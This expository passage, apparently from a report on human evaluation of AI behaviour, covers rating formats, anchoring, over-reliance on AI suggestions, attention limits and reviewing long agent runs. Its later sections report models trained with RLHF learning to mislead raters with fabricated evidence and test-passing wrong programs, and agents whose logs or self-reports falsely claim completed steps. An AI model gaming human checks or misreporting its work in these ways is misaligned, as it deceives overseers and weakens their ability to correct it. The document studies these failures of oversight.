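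Unlike the two chatbot studies, this one included repeated judgments. Each expert judged 30 pairs twice, and individual experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. The experts also scored 10 paintings twice, but Zhao and colleagues published no separate consistency figure for those scores, so the size of the format effect is still uncertain here too.

People judging translations also agreed more when they compared two side by side than when they marked the errors in one at a time, according to a study by Song and colleagues (2025) that Zhao and colleagues cite. The advantage of comparisons seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on how well raters know what to look for.

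### Choosing a format for the question

In these experiments, neither format consistently showed what people really want. Seeing both dictionaries left people better informed, because the number of entries matters to anyone who uses a dictionary. But comparing the chocolates misled people, because the extra chocolate added little to their enjoyment.

Sometimes neither verdict is clearly better. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. When they saw two settlements together, 75% preferred getting $600 while the neighbor got $800 over getting $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% found the equal split more acceptable. The unequal split gives them $100 more, but getting less than a neighbor causes real resentment. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that such experiments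 don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable.

The right format therefore depends on what a team wants to know. Comparisons work well for finding out which of two agents does a job better, especially when raters don't know what a typical attempt looks like. They also suit products whose customers compare options, such as image generators that offer several pictures at once.

Separate ratings are better than comparisons for deciding whether an agent is good enough to use, because a comparison between two bad agents still produces a winner. They are also closer to the experience of a user who sees only one answer, so they should help predict user satisfaction. They work best when raters have seen examples of good and bad work.

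A team that needs both a ranking and a standard can combine the formats. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings using comparisons, then used paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on to place that ranking on the five-point scale. Without those reference paintings, the scores from two methods of converting the comparisons differed by an average of 0.28 points instead of 0.16, although both methods still ranked the paintings almost identically.

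However, people who rate options one at a time can still remember earlier ones, so their ratings are not always fully separate judgments. Hsee and colleagues therefore describe joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. A rater who scores a hundred clips in a row will inevitably compare some of them. To get purely separate judgments, a team would have to show each rater only one clip, which would require far more raters.

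## How do earlier items and visible opinions anchor a rater?

Earlier clips and other people's or models' opinions can both change how a rater judges a clip. The opinions may appear on the screen as a sample answer with its score or an AI model's verdict.

### Anchoring, contrast and a shifting scale

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier item, number or opinion on a later judgment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts the classic experiment, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. Although the number was irrelevant to the question, the typical estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

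People often confuse anchoring with two other effects. Contrast pushes a judgment away from the previous item, so an ordinary clip looks worse after an excellent one. A shift in scale use changes what the numbers mean to the rater, so the same quality gets a different score later in the session. The table uses illustrative sizes to show how each effect could change the score of a robot clip that would otherwise get 60 out of 100.

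| Effect | Example | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The rater sees a sample clip with a score of 100 and moves a fifth of the way toward it | 68 |
| Contrast | The rater has just watched a clip worth 90, and the new clip suffers by comparison | 54 |
| Shift in scale use | The rater realizes how good the best clips are and gives every clip 10 points less | 50 |

An excellent clip can raise the next clip's score through anchoring or lower it through contrast. If both happen at once, the two effects may cancel out.

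### What viewers have already seen

The clearest example of a shifting scale comes from video-quality testing. *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies* (Pinson and Wolf, 2003) had 20 people watch half an hour of short clips and continuously rate the picture quality with a slider. The clips came from six earlier experiments, so the researchers could compare the new scores with the old ones. Half the viewers saw the clips in one order and half in another.

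In one order, a clip recorded on VHS tape came near the start, and several viewers rated it perfect because they had so far seen studio-quality video only in the training session. In the other order, it came after much better pictures, and its scores were closer to those from the original experiment. Four more clips from the same tape system showed the same effect more weakly. Across the 20 clips from the original experiment, old and new scores correlated at 0.93 when the tape clips came later and 0.80 when they came early. Excluding the five tape clips raised the 0.80 correlation to 0.96.

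These viewers seem to have treated the best picture they had seen so far as the top of the scale. The training session had shown them better pictures, so a few good examples at the start may not be enough to keep a viewer's scale steady. Pinson and Wolf recommended giving each viewer a different random order. This keeps the order from favoring the same clip for every viewer, though it does not correct any one viewer's scores.

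They also measured how long earlier video continues to affect the slider. They predicted one group's score for a given moment from the other group's score for the same moment, then adjusted for where each group's slider had been some seconds earlier. The adjustment improved the prediction only when it used slider positions from less than about 15 seconds earlier. From this and two other analyses, they concluded that viewers used at most the last 9 to 15 seconds of video.

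The 15-second limit is compatible with the videotape result, which depended on what viewers had seen over several minutes. The limit applies to the impression left by particular picture faults, while the videotape result concerns viewers' standard for "perfect", which can last much longer. The limit may also be specific to the method, since the instructions encouraged viewers to respond to rapid changes, and viewers needed six to eight seconds to move the slider up when a good clip followed a bad one. A 15-second pause between clips of AI behavior would therefore not guarantee independent ratings.

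### Do pairs protect against context?

Engineers often claim that paired methods are less sensitive to context. In one standard method, viewers see an original video and a damaged copy twice, in random order, and score both. The result is the difference between the two scores, so a viewer's strictness cancels out, as it did for the painting experts.

Pinson and Wolf took this claim from international testing guidelines and did not test it directly. They got a similar benefit by including the undamaged originals in the session without telling viewers, then subtracting each original's score from its damaged copy's score. Without the subtraction, the new scores explained about five percentage points less of the variation in the old ones.

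Viewers rating pairs also sometimes swapped the two scores, entering each in the other's box. For one clip, most viewers scored the original about 77 points above the damaged copy, but one viewer's answers put the original 75 points below. A rater who presses the wrong arrow key reverses the comparison in the same way.

### Earlier questions and first impressions

Presentation order also influences annotators, the people who label data for AI training. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite their own 2024 work as evidence of this in *Bias in the Loop*. The order of two questions about the same item can matter too. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when they answered that question first, but 39.3% when they were first asked about offensive language. Perhaps some of them felt that they had already registered their objection by marking a tweet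 as offensive.

But raters don't always carry over a first impression. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers chose every figure but presented them all as an AI's. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven. Early mistakes by an AI may therefore not make raters more careful, at least when they can check each answer on the screen.

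### A sample answer with a score of 100

Teams often show raters a reference answer to make their scores more consistent. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested whether the reference also acts as an anchor. They had 77 crowd workers rate the readability and coherence of replies from three early chatbots, using any numbers they liked. Forty-one of the workers also saw a standard reply with a score of 100 for both qualities. Some workers rated both qualities on one screen, and others on separate screens.

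| What workers saw | Average score | Consistency on readability | Consistency on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen, no reference | 58.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both questions on one screen, with reference | 72.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Separate screens, no reference | 61.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Separate screens, with reference | 69.0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference raised the average score by 14 points when both questions were on one screen and by about 8 when they were on separate screens. It also made workers agree more in three of the four comparisons, but people who all move toward the same number will agree more even if they are no more accurate.

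The higher scores may not be mistakes, because workers could use any numbers and a reference reply worth 100 also showed them what scale to use. The range of distortion figures similarly helped Hsee's students judge a CD player. Santhanam and colleagues had no true scores to check against, and acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the reference's number or its text caused the change.

### When raters see an AI's answer

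Unlike a number on a wheel, an AI's suggestion is often right, so following it can make sense. The risk is over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's suggestion and making a mistake that the rater would have avoided alone. Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because the AI's good suggestions may make up for its bad ones.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the panel's. Without help, the panels were right 62.5% of the time. When they saw three possible answers from the AI model Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, they were right 61.7% of the time. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet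 got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those it got right.

A second form of help divided each question into smaller parts, and Google's Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but again the panels corrected fewer of the AI's errors. For detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

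Listing several answers did not encourage much independent thought. The researchers shuffled Sonnet's three answers and hid its ranking. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list still picked the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying and 16% of the time in a set about values.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had better results with two suggested answers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, but only on questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI got right, and when it was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Without help, they got most of these questions wrong, so they had fewer correct answers to lose than Shi's panels.

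### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

What an AI assistant shows raters matters as much as whether they get its help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. One group worked alone, and nine others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right about 60% of the time.

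When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they did much better if the verdict was right and significantly worse if it was wrong. Overall, they were no more accurate than people working alone. The only version that significantly improved overall accuracy showed search results and quotations from websites but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict, so raters had to draw their own conclusions.

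| Study and type of help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, three suggested answers | Up 7.3 points | Down 16.1 points |
| Shi and colleagues, question divided into parts | Up 11.5 points | Down 14.4 points |
| Xu and colleagues, two suggested answers | Up 17.4 points | Up 5.3 points (not significant) |
| Jain and colleagues, evidence only | Up 8.0 points | Up 2.5 points (not significant) |

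In a later round with more practiced raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences. Showing the full output with the AI's verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate than they were alone. A team that tests an AI assistant on beginners may need to test it again once those beginners gain experience.

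Pointing to possible faults may work much like showing evidence. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had an AI mark suspected errors in translations before people corrected the marks and gave a final score. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, rating quality stayed the same, and the researchers found little over-reliance on the AI. The equivalent for a robot clip would be a marker at the moment of a possible collision, with no opinion on which robot did better.

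### Who follows the AI, and what it does to the data

Some raters are easier to mislead than others. In the emissions task, people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so Beck and colleagues found no loss of overall accuracy. Expertise helped only a little in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring. Tutors who saw a wrong AI label made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 76% for crowd workers.

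Suggestions can change people's answers even when a question has no single right answer and errors can't be counted. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. When people worked alone, the majority of a five-person panel chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested for the same excerpts. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display. All five panelists agreed with a suggestion 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted the suggested labels. People did not work faster with suggestions, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

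Showing raters an AI's suggestions can make the AI look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 answers against two sets of panel labels, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A reward model trained on the second set would partly learn GPT-4's suggestions, even though a person had approved every label.

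Earlier labels also anchor AI reviewers. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 business messages that an older model had labeled wrongly. It corrected 22% of the labels when the old label was hidden and 11% when it was shown.

### Does it help to decide first?

One precaution is to have raters answer before they see the AI's opinion. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual steps. Participants give an answer and say how confident they are, see the AI's answer and explanation, then confirm or change their own answer. The advice can't influence the first answer, so comparing it with the final answer shows what the advice changed.

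Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance, apparently because it makes people think the question through. Confidence also seems to affect whether people change their minds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 cases in which participants' first answers differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. If a rater with a confidence of 3 switched half the time, one with a confidence of 5 would switch about a quarter of the time. Confident raters' tendency to keep their answers is useful only if they are usually right. The analysis covered 27 people, all of whom decided first, so it doesn't show how often they would have agreed with the AI if they had seen its answer first.

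Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise their answer whenever an AI disagreed with it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Participants with more reason to worry about how they looked to others followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

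None of these experiments had people compare two AI behaviors. For a team collecting such comparisons, the strongest argument for having raters decide before they see the AI's answer is that the team can store each rater's first and final answers. It can use the final answers if they prove more accurate on pairs with a known winner, and it still has the independent ones if the final answers mostly copy the AI's.

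### Which anchors can change a choice between two behaviors?

A simple formula shows why some anchors affect scores but not choices. Suppose a clip would get the score $q$ from a rater under no outside influence. With all three effects present, its score becomes

$$\text{score} = a + s\,q + w(A-q) - k(p-q)$$

Here $A$ is an anchor and $w$ is the strength of its pull, while $p$ is the quality of the previous item and $k$ is the strength of the contrast. The numbers $a$ and $s$ describe scale use. A stricter rater has a lower $a$, and one who spreads scores more widely has a higher $s$. If all these influences are the same for two clips, the gap between their scores is

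$$(s-w+k)(q_1-q_2)$$

The anchor, the previous item and the rater's strictness don't change which of two clips wins if they affect both clips equally. If two clips are worth 60 and 50 and both scores move a fifth of the way toward an anchor of 100, they become 68 and 60. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the same clip wins. A sample score that applies equally to both clips, or an excellent pair shown just before them, should therefore mainly affect numerical ratings.

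There are exceptions. A smaller gap makes a tie or a careless choice more likely, and a stricter rater may answer "both bad" more often. A reference answer can also bias the rater toward whichever behavior resembles it. And if a team picks winners by comparing separate ratings, the influences on each clip may differ. A viewer who gave the videotape 100 early on and a studio recording 95 later would appear to prefer the videotape, but would be unlikely to choose it if the two were shown side by side.

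An anchor attached to only one clip can change the winner directly. If only the clip worth 50 has a score of 100 printed above it, the same pull raises its rating to 60 and produces a tie, and a slightly stronger pull makes it win.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) found that people favored passages labeled as human-written. They showed 556 people pairs of short passages, one from a translation of a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked them to choose which better matched a given style. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. In the Bradley–Terry model, the labels shifted the gap by about 0.28 points toward the passage labeled as human, enough to turn an even choice into 57% to 43%.

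This is a content-linked effect. Model names, an AI critic's score for each answer, and reward totals printed above robot clips could also produce this kind of effect. An AI's verdict on which of two behaviors is better is riskier still, because it directly favors one of them.

Hiding the labels avoids their effect without deceiving raters. Giving each passage the wrong label half the time would also balance out the effect, but raters would be deceived. The two labeled results average 54.7%, close to the 55.3% without labels.

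## What do raters miss when there is too much to take in?

Raters can overlook a serious fault even when it is in plain view and nobody has tried to influence them. People can follow only a few things at once and tend to notice what they are looking for. Psychologists measured these limits with moving shapes, films and medical scans, so applying them to judgments of AI behavior is an inference.

### Following several things at once

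In *Tracking Multiple Independent Targets* (1988), Pylyshyn and Storm showed people ten identical shapes and marked up to five of them as targets. All ten then moved at random, and people had to report changes to the targets while ignoring changes to the other shapes. In one experiment they were right 87% of the time. The researchers calculated that someone who checked the targets one by one would have been right at most about 40% of the time, so people were following several at once. Later experiments found that people can follow more objects when the objects move slowly.

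A rater watching one robot arm is well within this limit. But two side-by-side clips, each showing three warehouse robots, give the rater six moving robots to follow, plus whatever the robots are carrying. The rater will probably lose track of some robots and may miss a near collision between two they weren't following. Showing one clip at a time halves the number of robots to follow at once.

### Faults that raters are not looking for

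People can miss something large in the middle of the screen. For *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked 192 people to watch a short film of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game for about five seconds, and 46% of viewers did not notice. Among viewers who kept a single count, 64% noticed, compared with 45% of those who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes.

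Even experts can miss something conspicuous when they are searching for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

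A rater counting the plates a robot stacks could similarly overlook that it has left the stove on. A long list of criteria may make this worse, since the viewers who kept two counts missed more than those who kept one. Replaying the clip won't necessarily help if the rater watches for the same thing again. It would make more sense to ask a different question on the second viewing, such as whether the robot did anything dangerous.

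### Faults that almost never happen

Even when people know what to look for, they miss it more often if it rarely appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did. People give up each search sooner when they rarely find anything.

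When raters miss a rare fault, a reward model could underestimate how bad it is. Suppose an agent does its job slightly better than its rival, which earns it 1 point, but also deletes a customer's records, which loses it 5. Raters who notice the deletion put the agent 4 points behind and choose it only 2% of the time, while those who miss it put the agent 1 point ahead and choose it 73% of the time.

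| Share of raters who miss the deletion | Share of comparisons the agent wins | Estimated cost of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 5 points |
| 7% | 7% | 3.6 points |
| 30% | 23% | 2.2 points |

The deletion is equally harmful in every row. If raters miss it as often as Wolfe's participants missed rare tools, the Bradley–Terry model will estimate its harm at less than half the true value.

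Some of these misses are slips that people would correct if they could. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people made far fewer errors when they could change their last answer, because many had pressed "nothing there" out of habit and realized it a moment later. An undo button would be a simple precaution. However, Wolfe and colleagues found in the same year that rare targets remained a problem in more realistic baggage searches. Occasional short bursts of trials with many targets and immediate feedback did help.

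A team could do the same by mixing in clips with known faults and telling raters when they miss one. This takes rating time, and raters who expect more faults may see faults that aren't there.

### Long sessions and breaks

Attention to rare events also declines within a session. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) tested people who watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that. When people alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests, performance did not decline.

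The evidence that very short breaks help is less clear. Ariga and Lleras (2011) found that people who briefly switched to another task twice during a long monitoring session kept up their performance, but Helton and Russell (2012) did not find the same benefit.

Experts can also become less accurate after a full day's work. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (2010), Krupinski and colleagues tested 40 radiologists on bone X-rays before and after a day of reading scans. Given one X-ray with a fracture and one without, a radiologist would rate the one with the fracture as more suspicious about 88.5% of the time before work and 85.2% afterward. That small drop raises the error rate by more than a quarter.

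The International Telecommunication Union recommends sessions of up to half an hour for video-quality tests, which fits Mackworth's result. Comparing clips is more varied than watching a clock, so raters might stay attentive longer. A team could test this by repeating some early pairs late in the session and checking whether the answers get worse.

If raters are still learning a task, their improvement could hide the effects of fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with people supervising a coding agent, participants checked the agent's work better in the second round than in the first.

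### Shortcuts in judging text

A rater who is tired or in a hurry can save a lot of time by judging text answers by how they look. If two answers each make ten factual claims and each claim takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes ten minutes, so the rater can finish six comparisons in an hour. The rater can see at a glance which answer is longer, better organized or more confident. These cues are often useful, because a longer answer may cover more of the question, but a model can also learn to produce them without improving its answers.

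Crowd workers seem to give more weight to faults they can see quickly. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, and another group gave the same texts overall scores from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered it much less.

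This may partly reflect what people care about, since a refusal is useless and a small factual error may not matter. But the workers also had trouble finding factual errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write in a cautious or an assertive tone, then checked some of the answers carefully themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Answers in which workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
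|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, yet workers marked the fewest in them. The researchers checked only a sample, and they were not neutral judges because they knew what they were testing. But bias is unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap.

In the first experiment, workers more than 97% of the time gave lower scores to answers that belonged to a different question, so they were not simply careless. But those checks only caught people who weren't reading at all, not people who read an answer and believed it.

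Lack of time probably played a part. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they were supposed to look up facts online and check both answers for several other kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues did not test whether workers with more time would have found more errors.

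The workers' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. They marked more factual errors in answers written for a different question, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. When workers checked an answer for errors just before scoring it, their overall score depended more on those errors. A team that cares about accuracy could therefore ask raters about it before asking which answer is better.

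### Length, formatting and expert raters

Hosking and colleagues also found that workers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. Formatting seems to matter less than length. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), an analysis by Arena's operators, estimated that length affected votes far more than lists, headings or bold type did.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians. The answers they preferred tended to be longer. Long answers also had a higher rate of accuracy failures (50%, compared with 24% for short ones), though harder questions may explain both the length and the failures.

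The same clinicians also rated both answers in 5,168 comparisons for accuracy, harmlessness, clarity and completeness. The researchers measured how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing.

| Features used to predict the choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.55 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.59 |
| All of these, plus refusals and referrals to other care | 0.73 |

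Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the choices than safety does. But the two groups of features overlap a great deal, since their separate scores add up to more than 1 while their combined score is only 0.73. Completeness is also more than a surface feature in medicine, because an answer that omits a warning sign can be dangerous.

In 39% of comparisons, clinicians chose an answer that they rated no more accurate than the other. They rated it less accurate in only 2.1%. In nearly all the rest of that 39%, they gave both answers the same accuracy score, so they had to choose on some other basis. The ratings therefore suggest that clinicians rarely preferred an answer they knew was less accurate. But the ratings can't show how often clinicians missed an error, because a missed error would not lower the score.

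### Does the opening of an answer count too much?

If raters skim, the first lines of an answer might influence them too much. Termignon and colleagues, who run the French comparison site compar:IA, describe this as a known bias in preference data. They also warn that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully. But the source they cite for the influence of first lines is not about how people read.

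*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models compare answers that are identical except for a short opening phrase, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." One model trained on votes about legal advice preferred the version with "I am a woman." about 90% of the time. This shows that a few added words can sway a reward model, but the experiment did not test whether human raters give too much weight to the first part of an answer.

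*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) gives more relevant but still indirect evidence. The researchers trained reward models on answers cut to a fraction of their length. On a safety test, a model trained on whole answers scored 79%, one trained on the first half of each answer scored 80%, and one trained on the first quarter scored 76%. The opening therefore contains most of what a model needs to predict people's choices. But the scores would also be similar if people read every word, because an answer that starts well usually continues well.

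It is plausible that people give too much weight to the opening of an answer, but the evidence that Termignon and colleagues cite does not establish it. A direct test would place the same error at the beginning of an answer for some raters and at the end for others.

### Wrong answers that pass a quick check

Raters' shortcuts matter more once a model trains on their judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared answers from the same models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

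The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model built from Arena votes and the other using one built from people's judgments of similar arguments. They trained the programming model to pass the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests per program.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
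|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved the models' answers more often after RLHF, although the models were barely more accurate. On the reading task, raters also approved more of the wrong answers with complete confidence.

The models had learned to pass the checks that people had time to make. On the reading task, they argued more consistently and made up more believable evidence. Their programs became harder to read, so students relied more on tests, but wrong programs often passed all three to five of them. In one example, a program that passed only 27% of the full test set fooled a student. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

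Raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used nearly all of their three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed.

The time limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't explain the increase by itself. Wen and colleagues didn't test a group with more time, so we can't tell how much a longer limit would have helped. The programming reward was a stand-in for human judgment, designed around a shortcut the researchers had already seen. But when they trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from rewarding answers that pass a quick check.

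### What to show from a long agent run

An agent that works for hours produces far more than anyone can read in three minutes. Showing raters a short clip doesn't solve this. If one step in a 1,000-step run is a serious mistake, a random excerpt of 20 steps will contain it only 2% of the time. Even then, the rater may not recognize it. If the agent deletes a folder, for example, the rater can't tell from the excerpt whether the user asked for that 800 steps earlier.

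Raters therefore need some other view of the whole run. Each of the usual choices leaves something out.

| What raters see | What it helps them judge | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | Whether the work looks right | Risky actions along the way, or guesses that look like facts |
| Full log | The order of the recorded actions | Important steps among hundreds of routine ones |
| Screenshots | What the agent had on its screen at certain moments | Actions between pictures, or text further down a page |
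| Summary | The overall plan | Steps that went wrong, if the summary omits or misreports them |
| Links to sources | Where information came from | Filters and searches the agent used on each page |
| Changed files | The exact edits to a program or document | Commands, messages and other actions that left no trace in the files |

Most of a full log is irrelevant, even though showing all of it seems the safest choice. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs in which agents looked things up or completed tasks on websites. The average run had 12 steps, and only three of them helped show whether the answer was right. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The useful steps would be much harder to find in a run of several hours.

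Logs can also be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to order pizza and two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added all three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two items.

No display easily shows what an agent failed to do. In another task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. It often could not find the price for a young visitor, so it estimated one. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in the state, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants realized this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

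### Summaries that make mistakes look reasonable

Shortening an agent's log can make it easier to read but make the agent's work harder to judge. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's work: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The full log was always available.

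| Summary | Wrong results that people judged correctly | Right results that people judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried it out correctly. The checklist directs attention to whether the result meets each requirement. But people saw each kind of summary with a different set of only three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. People also took longer with the checklist and more often went back to the full log, which may have helped them find errors.

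### How well people check an agent's work

Three experiments from 2026 compared a standard display with an improved one. In a follow-up with 12 new participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the log and linked each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Zhang and colleagues had 14 people check answers from web agents. Their display, HANSEL, picks out the pages that support an answer and shows working copies of them, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues had eight people look up facts about what agents had done during research tasks, such as how long a step took or which files the agent had produced.

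| Experiment | Accuracy, standard and new display | Average time, standard and new display | Confidence out of 7, standard and new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, checklist | 73%, 77% | 233 seconds, 221 seconds | 4.2, 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, working pages | 75%, 82% | 168 seconds, 130 seconds (correct answers only) | 4.8, 6.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, AgentGUI | 80%, 93% | 145 seconds, 90 seconds | Not reported |

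The new displays saved time in all three experiments, but accuracy clearly improved only in the third. Participants in that experiment answered specific questions and had guidance on where to look, so the result shows that a better display helps people find a fact they already know they need. One person's score of 50% with the standard display made the improvement look larger.

Finding an unknown error is harder. Half of the results in the checklist experiment were wrong, and the published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The new display's small gain in overall accuracy came entirely from correct results, two of which people had rejected with the standard display. When the agent was wrong, people gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with working pages and 17 of 28 with the standard display, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

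Confidence rose more than accuracy did. When people in the checklist experiment accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 3.6 with the standard display and 4.8 with the new one. With the new display, they were more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one (4.2). The checklist may have contributed, because it showed a green check mark whenever the agent had reported meeting a requirement, even if the report was false. A team that gives more weight to confident raters could therefore favor the wrong answers.

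The researchers also prepared the checklists and highlights by hand. Automatic selection can leave out what matters. In a separate test, HANSEL's software missed 14% of the pages that people considered important. Raters who trust the selection may never look for those pages.

### When people notice a problem but still fail to fix it

Coding agents' work is also hard to check because a program can run normally while doing the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* traced 71 attempts by people to check work with such hidden faults. In one task, people asked an agent to total a customer's charges, treating approved, refunded and canceled amounts differently. The agent handled refunds incorrectly. To succeed, people had to notice the error, get the code corrected and check the new version.

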